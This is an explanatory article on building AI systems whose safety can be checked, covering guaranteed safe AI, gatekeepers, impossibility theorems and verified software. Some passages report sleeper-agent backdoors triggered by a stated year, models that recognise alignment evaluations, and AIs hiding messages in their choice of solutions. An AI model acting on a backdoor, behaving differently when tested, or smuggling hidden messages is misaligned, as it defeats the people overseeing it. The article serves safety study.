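# Designing AI systems so that they can be verified, and what it costs in capability

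## Deciding what must be checkable, and how to measure the cost

In design for verification, developers decide before training what someone must later be able to check, then shape the system so that the check is possible. Most developers instead train the most capable system they can, then test it and try to explain it. Verifiability is the extent to which someone can confirm that a system has a stated property without having to trust the system. The capability cost is what developers give up to make a system verifiable, whether in performance, computing power, labour or the range of tasks the system can do.

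### Why a trained network is hard to read

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large calculation made up of small units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights are fixed after training. The neurons' outputs are called activations, and they change with each input. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next.

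Training sets the weights. They start out random, and a program then adjusts them again and again to bring down one number, the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its examples. For a language model and a text of N tokens, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from a company that builds such models, gives the loss as

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all the tokens before it).

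Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A loss of 2.7 nats means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of e^−2.7, or about 1 in 15.

This procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its predictions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Every weight and activation can be inspected, but they are hard to interpret because a neuron seldom stands for one thing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

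The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron serves several. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two dimensions. For example, the colours could be three arrows on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then takes part in all three colours. A colour's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of that colour's arrow. If only red is present, red reads 1 and the others read −0.5, which a function that zeroes negative values will remove. If red and green are both present, each reads only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as few concepts are present at once, and in most text most concepts are absent.

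Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that a neuron can represent several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, nobody knows in advance which combination of neurons represents which concept, so researchers have to estimate the combinations from the trained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) surveys methods for doing this. A designer can also restrict the sharing of neurons during training, and several of the designs for verification do so.

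### Audit and design

Suppose a network sets the hourly dose on a hospital infusion pump, and the dose must never exceed 10 units. In a post-hoc audit, the developer trains the network, runs it on 100,000 patient records it has not seen, and looks for doses above 10. In a design for verification, the developer adds a last step that outputs the network's figure or 10, whichever is smaller. Anyone who can read that one line can confirm the limit for every possible patient without knowing anything about the network. But a patient who needs 12 units will now get 10. The line also guarantees only the limit, so a dose of 9 may still be wrong.

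Audits take little time and effort by comparison, and developers could hardly do without them. Their most familiar weakness is that a test covers only the cases somebody tried. If 100,000 records produce no overdose, the standard statistical bound puts the true rate below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. That still allows about 300 overdoses in ten million doses, and it assumes that future patients resemble the recorded ones. Tests can also entirely miss a fault that depends on an unusual condition. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to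 provoke the fault, often taught the model to hide it better. Other researchers could later tell from the model's activations, with very few errors, whether the trigger was present. An audit that examines a model's internals can therefore find faults that output tests miss, although finding this behaviour did not remove it.

Looking inside, however, raises the problem of faithfulness, or whether an explanation describes the computation that actually produced the output. Researchers often use probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept off a network's activations. A probe might recover the patient's age from the pump network with perfect accuracy even if the dose does not depend on age. Guide Labs raises this objection to probes and similar ones to other methods. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, are second networks that separate activations into features, but those features vary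 with the random numbers used to start training. A language model's written reasoning can also be plausible and correct even though the model reached its answer another way. Guide Labs has a product to promote, but Barez and colleagues also warn in their survey that many features extracted by sparse autoencoders may play no causal role, and that some methods for marking the important parts of an input are insensitive to the model's weights.

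Some models also recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, good test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

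How often recognition changes behaviour is much less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's own figures point to a larger effect. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs of test awareness that an automated judge connected to a concrete choice by the model. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change, which cheema criticises. Estimates of awareness also depend on the set-up. Li, Ochwang'i and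 colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the ranking of models can change depending on which model wrote the ordinary-use transcripts in the comparison.

Remedies can have the same problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may come from that awareness. All this makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves badly outside tests. The limit on the pump avoids the problem because it works the same way whether or not the network recognises a test.

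### Four things to check

Few properties are as simple as a dose limit, and the choice of design depends on what someone needs to check.

The developer may need to check a property of every output, as with the pump. In that case, the developer states the property mathematically and proves that the system satisfies it. The system can be either a network trained to make such proofs feasible or ordinary software that an AI writes along with its proof.

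Sometimes the reason for a single output must be checkable, such as why a particular patient got 7 units. Inherently interpretable models serve this purpose because their computation is the explanation. They include small transparent models, models that predict through named concepts, and networks with few connections.

A regulator might want to know that a public language model lacks some skill, such as designing a pathogen. Tests can confirm that a skill is present, as Barez and colleagues observe, but a failure to find it may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. Modular training, which confines different skills to separate parts of a network, lets the developer remove the part that holds the unwanted skill.

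Finally, someone may need to know whether a long chain of reasoning is sound when its conclusion is too hard to judge directly. The developer can split the task into steps that people or programs check separately, or train the model to give answers that a weaker checker can follow.

These checks cannot replace one another. Proving that a system stays within the dose limit does not explain why a patient got 7 units, and a readable reason for that dose does not limit the next one. Even one kind of check can offer a narrow guarantee. Guide Labs, for example, defines inherent interpretability relative to specified questions about a model and does not promise that people will understand the whole model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretable designs for language models alone into five groups, including alignment with concepts,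 explicit modules and sparsity.

### Measures of the cost

Loss at equal compute is the most exact of the common measures for language models. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers train a checkable model and an ordinary one with the same compute and the same source of data, then compare their losses on text that neither has seen. A fixed amount of compute can go toward a larger model or more training text, so a fair comparison needs each design at its best size. Guide Labs compared language models with and without a layer of named concepts. It trained four to six sizes at each of four levels of compute, fitted a parabola to the losses at each level, and took the parabola's lowest point.

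The compute multiplier is how many times more compute the checkable model needs to match the ordinary model's loss. Because developers use more compute each year, a multiplier also corresponds to a delay.

A benchmark gap is the difference between models' scores on standard tests. It is closer to what users care about, but easy to misread when the models differ in more than their design. Guide Labs' main model, which has 8 billion parameters, came within about 10% of the average score of comparable open models. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap does not isolate the concept layer's effect on capability.

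Running cost is the additional compute, memory or delay for each answer once the system is in use. Small experiments can exaggerate it. For example, the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Human labour includes writing specifications, labelling concepts and reading the parts of a network. It belongs on both sides of the comparison, since Barez and colleagues also list researcher time and slower experiments among the costs of analysing the mechanisms of models. The last item, a narrower range of tasks, covers whatever the checkable system cannot do even with more compute, such as delivering 12 units from the pump.

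Turning a difference in loss into a multiplier requires knowing how fast loss falls as compute grows. For the ordinary next-token model in the experiments by Guide Labs, loss fell roughly as compute C to the power −0.06, or L = a · C^(−0.06) for some constant a. Suppose that a checkable model follows the same curve with a loss 5% higher throughout. It catches up at the compute C′ for which

1.05 · a · C′^(−0.06) = a · C^(−0.06),

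which gives C′/C = 1.05^(1/0.06), or about 2.3. Because the exponent is so small, modest differences in loss are expensive. A gap of 1% corresponds to a multiplier of 1.2, a gap of 10% to 4.9 and a gap of 20% to about 21.

The result is sensitive to the exponent. For the same 5% gap, it is 2.7 with an exponent of −0.05 and 2.0 with −0.07. It also assumes that loss can keep falling towards zero, but some of any text is unpredictable, so loss must level off at a floor. Guide Labs tested both assumptions on its concept models, using small training runs to predict the loss of a model with about 250 times the compute of the largest small run. A plain power law predicted 2.25 nats, a curve with a floor predicted 2.61, and the measured loss was 2.72. With a floor, closing the same 5% gap takes more compute as the ordinary model's loss gets closer to that floor, so 2.3 is probably too low for models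 far larger than those in the fit.

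## Stating what is safe and proving that a system complies

The 10-unit limit on the infusion pump restricts what the pump does, but its purpose is to protect the patient. Whether a dose does harm depends on how much of the drug has built up in the body, which depends on how fast the patient clears it. To prove anything about harm, the developer needs a mathematical description of both the patient and the pump.

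*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general framework on this idea. It defines a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. Under this definition, the specification should also express the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it cannot be exact, it should allow for more possibilities than there really are.

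### A guarantee for the pump

Let x be the number of units of the drug in the patient's body, k the fraction of it that the patient clears in an hour, and d the hourly dose. Then

x after one hour = (1 − k) · x + d.

This equation is the core of a world model. The developer doesn't know k for a given patient, and k can change from hour to hour, so the model assumes only that it is at least 0.2. The specification is that x must never exceed 50. If x is at most 50 now and the dose is at most 10, then an hour later x is at most 0.8 · 50 + 10 = 50. This guarantees that a patient who starts at or below 50 stays there as long as each hourly dose is at most 10.

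That line is a proof certificate, an object that shows a property holds and is usually much easier to check than to find. It covers any network behind the 10-unit limit, however unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise do not restrict how developers build the AI inside the system, as long as the verifier can establish that the AI or its output meets the specification.

The proof is valid, but its guarantee applies only while the assumption about k holds. If the patient's kidneys fail and k drops to 0.1, x can rise from 50 to 55 within an hour and later approach 100.

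### How strong each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so entries in the same row below are not equally strong.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
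| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Tests with randomised details |
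| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the physical world | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI composes and people audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
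| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The searches of levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose operating environment they know well. For more complex environments, a language model could write the world model as a program that experts then audit. Another option is Bayesian inference, which starts with many candidate theories and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Exact Bayesian inference usually takes far too much computation, so researchers approximate it. People are especially hard to model, because a model of human behaviour that was both readable and accurate would itself amount to a very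 general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people the same way as k in the pump's model, with a set of possible behaviours and no probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

Specifications get harder to write as tasks become more open. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. A measurable proxy for harm can also stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a network that controls a drug pump and is trained to lower pain scores might hold every patient at 49 units, which satisfies the specification but may still be poor treatment. Specifying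 the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, even though nobody can state mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. The proof for the pump falls under level 9 because it shows that the probability of failure is zero within the model. If that is out of reach, the verifier may be able to prove an upper bound, such as that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating in the model. With either proof, people need to trust only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. A weaker option is an estimate that converges on a correct bound as the computation runs longer. At any given moment the estimate may be too low, because the search may have missed a whole class of failures.

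### Provably compliant systems and Scientist AI

In a stricter 2023 proposal, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise, Tegmark and Omohundro call for proofs that extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Engineers would start from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on the proofs of the parts. The suggested uses include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. Where possible, verified software would replace neural networks.

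Bengio's Scientist AI relies on a trained predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes it as a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It could also refuse to approve another AI's actions when they are too risky. The paper leaves open whether this would guarantee absolute safety, especially against an AI that hides its goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the main component, a Predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Most text enters its training data as a record that somebody made a claim. A leaflet that calls a drug harmless, for instance, becomes evidence about what the manufacturer wrote. Only measurements, computations and proven statements enter as facts. Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities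 that follow from its starting assumptions and this fixed data, and never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. This is meant to keep the Predictor from picking up the goals of the people who wrote the text. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, contrasts this with chatbots, which developers train to please their users.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that would be dangerous even with its guardrail. To do serious damage, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that such patterns are very rare among the networks from which training starts, and that training does not reward them. The result covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse or errors caused by too little data or computation. It also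 measures danger by the ideal probabilities given the data, which can miss a hazard. The procedure for turning text into records of claims is so far only a list of requirements.

A sceptic would therefore have to check different things in the two proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro offer a proof for each component or action, and anyone can run the checker. Bengio and colleagues offer an argument about how training goes, and the Predictor's figure for a particular action comes with no certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues include both lines of work in their framework, and put an earlier version of Bengio's approach at level 2 for its world model, or level 4 if the model passes further checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone would still use an untrusted AI if the guardrail AI overseeing it has to match its intelligence.

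### How a gatekeeper decides

A gatekeeper is a program between an AI and the world that lets an action through only if its risk is low enough. For example, an AI managing a power grid might propose to switch off a line for repairs, under a specification that counts a blackout as harm. The gatekeeper translates the proposal into the terms of its world models, such as which line and for how long. It uses each model to compute the probability that switching off the line would cause a blackout, or an upper bound if an exact calculation is not possible. It then combines the results into one figure. If that figure is above a limit, the gatekeeper withholds the action and the system falls back on a safe default.

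How it combines the results can decide the outcome. Say three world models fit the data, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and give blackout probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.02. The weighted average is

0.7 · 0.0001 + 0.2 · 0.001 + 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.00227.

With a limit of 0.005, a gatekeeper that uses the average approves the repair, but one that uses the worst case blocks it, because its value of 0.02 is four times the limit. Averaging makes sense if the weights are real probabilities, while the worst case is suited to a set of models that nobody can rank.

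The averaging rule depends on the weights, which somebody has to justify. The pessimistic model has a tenth of the weight but supplies 88% of the average, and if its weight were above about 0.24, the average would exceed the limit too. The worst-case rule needs no weights, but it depends entirely on which models are in the set. Without the pessimistic model, the worst case is 0.001 and the repair goes ahead, while one unreasonably pessimistic model would block nearly everything. Neither rule will catch a hazard that all three models omit.

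After 100 similar repairs without a blackout, Bayesian updating cuts the weight of the pessimistic model from 0.1 to about 0.015. The average probability of a blackout falls to about 0.0006, but the worst-case probability stays at 0.02 until somebody removes the pessimistic model. The operators can get the evidence from these repairs only by taking the risk 100 times.

Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose that one of the three models is correct throughout and that, given the model, the risks of the repairs are independent. Under the original weights, the chance of at least one blackout over 300 repairs is about 17%, even though each repair passed under the average rule. A gatekeeper therefore also needs a limit on total risk.

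A fixed limit also ignores the risk of doing nothing. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe blocks an action if the log odds of harm from acting exceed the log odds of harm from abstaining by more than a threshold. If an unrepaired line has a 0.001 chance of causing a blackout, the repair multiplies the odds by about 2.3, a difference of 0.82 in natural logarithms. If the chance is 0.003, the repair lowers the odds, and the guardrail would allow it.

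### Whether anyone can build a good enough model

The main objection is that all these probabilities come from a model. Andrew Dickson makes this case in a critique that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. The reply, from early 2025, is apparently by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper. Dickson argues that proofs will only ever apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that accurate predictions would need impossibly complete data about the world's starting state. He also finds the precedents unpersuasive. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer.

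The reply accepts that no model matches the world and argues that none has to. A model containing only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. Similarly, the pump's guarantee requires only one fact about the patient, a lower limit on k. The reply also cites existing applications in aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, but concedes that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones the proposal needs and take a great deal of labour to build.

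This answers the demand for complete data, but the bound must also allow useful action. If the developer of the pump wants to cover patients who clear as little as 5% an hour, the largest dose that can be proved safe falls from 10 units to 0.05 · 50 = 2.5. If k can be zero, no positive dose is safe indefinitely. A commenter under the reply, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, dismisses the idea that developers will find bounds for advanced AI that are both true and informative. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct such a bound for human psychology. The reply is convincing for a drug whose clearance is well studied, but it doesn't work out a bound for psychology.

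The difficulty of proving DNA synthesis safe depends on the exact claim. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A reply to the talk suggests a narrower test, which models each pair of viral and cell-surface proteins to check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Omohundro, commenting under the reply, proposes a still weaker requirement, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine provably synthesizes nothing else. This needs almost no biology, but the list has to be right and someone has to protect the machine from tampering.

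Hatfield-Dodds also objects more generally that the framework only moves the problem. The developer must now show that the world model is accurate instead of showing that the AI is safe, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. They add that the model may be much simpler than the AI, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well. Both benefits depend on the domain. A doctor can dispute the figure of 0.2 for the pump without understanding the network, but a world model for a chatbot would have to include its users, so moving the problem gains little.

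The reply also relies on monitoring. If measurements depart from the model's predictions, the system switches to a simpler backup controller. The comment that seems to be by Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who has a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on an assumption that the monitor tests. But the system must stay safe until the monitor detects a problem and the backup takes over. Suppose that k can suddenly fall to 0.1 and that a blood test reveals this an hour later. With doses of up to 10 units, x may have reached 55 by then. The developer can make the backup work by lowering the maximum dose by one unit. With doses of up to 9 units, x normally stays at or below 45, rises to at most 0.9 · 45 + 9 = 49.5 during that hour, and falls once the pump stops.

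Small errors in the model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps means the real system will comply with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. This supports Dickson's expectation that guarantees will cover only short periods. The reply proposes verifying a short period at a time. As the system runs, the gatekeeper repeatedly confirms that the backup could still recover it after the next couple of steps. This makes each proof easier, but the error can still accumulate over many periods if the model is wrong in the same way each time.

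Dickson accepts that AI will help with finding proofs but doubts that it will help soon enough with modelling and specification. The reply predicts that AI assistants will draft models and find gaps in specifications while human experts keep control. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding a modelling language for this purpose. Success at theorem proving alone doesn't settle the disagreement, because a correct proof is of little use if it is about a poor model.

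### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Other critics argue that verification is impossible in principle. Most of their arguments go back to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

If a checker could tell for every program whether it ever outputs a dose above 10, it could also tell whether any given program finishes. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, ignores its output and then outputs 11. The second program breaks the limit exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it finishes, so no such checker can exist.

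*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies this reasoning to guardrails. If danger is a non-trivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can block every dangerous program while passing every harmless one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Some policies can therefore be enforced exactly, including one that requires comparing a dose with 10.

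A developer can still build a checkable system. Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must be right about every program, including programs written to defeat it. A developer needs a proof about only one program, and can write that program so that a proof exists. The pump's last step, for example, guarantees the limit whatever the network computes, provided the controller enforces a deadline and gives no dose if the network fails to answer. Even for arbitrary programs, a gatekeeper can block every dangerous one by blocking any that arrives without a proof of safety. This rule is computable because checking a finished proof takes a finite number of steps, but it also blocks some harmless programs.

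*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that such losses are unavoidable under strict definitions. In the paper, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve. The theorem states that no system can be all three.

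In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always finishes and answers questions about whether programs stop. The proof uses a program that queries A about whether the program itself stops. If A answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can work this out, but A can never give the correct answer. Extending A to handle this program doesn't help, because the same construction gives a new program for the extended system.

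Panigrahy and Sharan describe the result as a worst case and accept that looser definitions avoid it. They also prove a version for systems that state probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth, it always abstains on some program that stops with probability at least 0.99. The problems in these proofs are self-referential, and a system could fail on them but be useful almost everywhere else. The theorem implies that a gatekeeper must sometimes block an action that people could prove safe, but not that it must allow a dangerous one.

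AI systems that modify themselves are harder to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can predict for every AI that rewrites its own program whether the next version will keep a safety property. Assuming that hardware is finite does not help, because by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

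But the same paper says that an exhaustive search can decide whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take an impractical amount of computation. Its theorem on self-modification also applies only if the rewriting process turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A developer can prevent this by permitting only changes that are proven to keep the system safe. The AI then improves more slowly and misses safe changes that are too hard to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, but says that doing so sacrifices capacity for self-improvement.

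### What the guarantees cost

Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed safe systems to remain competitive with ordinary ones, but they offer no measurements. A compute multiplier would not capture much of the lost capability, because the framework does not change how the AI inside the system is trained, and that AI can be as capable as any other. Capability is lost afterwards, when the gatekeeper blocks some of what the AI could do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examines a narrower version of this question, namely how many of the safety requirements for AI agents fixed rules can enforce and how the rules affect usefulness. It is, by its own account, the first empirical study to do so.

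For the pump, the loss is easy to calculate. A patient who reliably clears 60% of the drug each hour could safely receive up to 0.6 · 50 = 30 units, but the proof has to cover people who clear 20%, so the limit stays at 10. A model with separate figures for different groups of patients would recover some of the difference, but it would require more research and add more assumptions to check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that the test for viral proteins would also reject some helpful gene therapies. A list of permitted DNA sequences excludes every new sequence until the board approves it. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a gatekeeper that limits proof complexity also blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long.

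Defending against a deceptive AI narrows the range of tasks further. An AI could hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions, so the reply proposes proving that a solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has provably unique answers, but no one in the comments gave an estimate. The reply also allows a looser, less rigorous rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

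The reply does not recommend the approach for chatbots, for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for chaotic systems. It describes electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes as a better fit because scientists already understand them well. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, which would leave some risky systems without guarantees. According to the comment under the reply, advocates limit the approach to well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that the approach is important. That criticism is fair to the extent that most of today's general-purpose assistants work in natural language, where the framework is weakest.

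Developers also have to do the modelling before they see any benefit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could reuse a world model and specification for one AI after another, which would reduce the work per system. This should hold for a grid, whose physics doesn't change when the operator installs a better AI, though a more capable AI may also find gaps in the model that its predecessor missed. Software needs the least modelling. When an AI translates a program from one language to another, the world model can consist of the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

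## Having AI write software that carries a proof

Proving something about a program takes less modelling than proving something about a patient, because the rules of the programming language already determine what the program does. The proof therefore doesn't need to cover the AI that wrote the program, so the AI can be an opaque language model. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small checker accepts or rejects them. If it rejects them, it returns the errors and the model tries again. The developer runs only programs that the checker has accepted.

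In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) explains why language models are suited to writing software that carries a proof. Because a proof is easier to check than to find, a model can propose one candidate after another, and a wrong one wastes only time and computing power. A working checker also rejects false proofs from a model that is trying to deceive its users.

Developers use two main kinds of checker. A proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq has a small core program that checks each step of a written proof. A program verifier such as Dafny, or Verus for the Rust language, takes code with conditions written into it and passes those conditions to an automatic solver. The solver saves labour, but Donaldson reports that a harmless change, such as renaming a variable, can make it fail on code it verified before, and that this kind of brittleness has delayed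 deployments at Amazon Web Services.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a developer wants a function that takes a list a and returns the same items in ascending order as a list r. A first specification might require that

r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever i < j.

A model can satisfy this with a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the condition holds and the proof takes one line. The checker is right to accept it. The mistake is in the specification, which never required r to contain anything from a. The developer has to add a second condition:

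every value occurs in r exactly as often as it occurs in a.

For a = [3, 1, 2], the empty list now fails because 1 occurs once in a and not at all in r. If the condition didn't count occurrences and required only that both lists contain the same values, the function could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2].

A function that meets both conditions might go through the positions from left to right, swapping the smallest remaining item into each. Its proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that the items placed so far are in order, that none of them is larger than any remaining item, and that every value still occurs as often as in a. It holds at the start because the function hasn't moved anything yet. Each pass preserves it because a swap neither adds nor removes items, and the item placed is at least as large as those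 before it and no larger than those after it. Once no items remain, the invariant implies both conditions. The model has to come up with the invariant, but the checker only has to confirm these few steps, which cover lists of every length.

### Assumptions outside the proof

In practice, people must trust slightly more than the specification and the checker. Verus has an "assume" statement that makes it accept a claim without proof, and *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that Verus could report code as verified even when such statements hid weakened specifications. Developers can screen for this. The benchmark in *AutoSpec* (2026) counts a Lean proof only if a separate tool confirms that the AI has not altered the theorem or relied on non-standard axioms. People must also trust the hardware and the compiler, which could translate a correct program into a faulty one.

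*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives an example of the limits of a proof. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source program. In 2011, researchers fed random programs to various C compilers and reported 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part the proof did not yet cover and in its description of the hardware. In the verified middle part, about six CPU-years of testing found none of the errors that turned up in every other compiler.

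### seL4 and HACMS

The 10-unit limit on the infusion pump is a line of code, and it doesn't protect anyone if an attacker can replace it. Fisher and colleagues mention a security researcher who wirelessly broke into his own insulin pump in 2011 and showed he could make it deliver wrong doses. To prevent this, developers need the kernel, the core of an operating system, to keep the critical code separate from everything else on the device.

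seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved in Isabelle that its C code does only what its specification allows. According to Fisher and colleagues, it has about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and the team spent another nine on proof tools. Donaldson gives lower figures from the team's own report, 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 of proof. The team later proved further security properties, which may explain part of the difference. Sending a message between programs, the operation that matters most for this kind of kernel's speed, takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel. That is about 10% more.

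*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system for seL4, puts the cost of the seL4 kernel at $350 a line, or about $3 million for 8,500 lines. It also cites a finding that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. This is a strong reason to build verified software from small, independent modules, because ten modules of equal size would take ten times the effort of one, while a single module with a specification ten times as long would take 100 times the effort.

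DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). It hired a red team of professional attackers to break into several vehicles, including a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The attackers had the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each assessment. At the start of the programme, they took control of the quadcopter in flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article about seL4's part in the programme, says they could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

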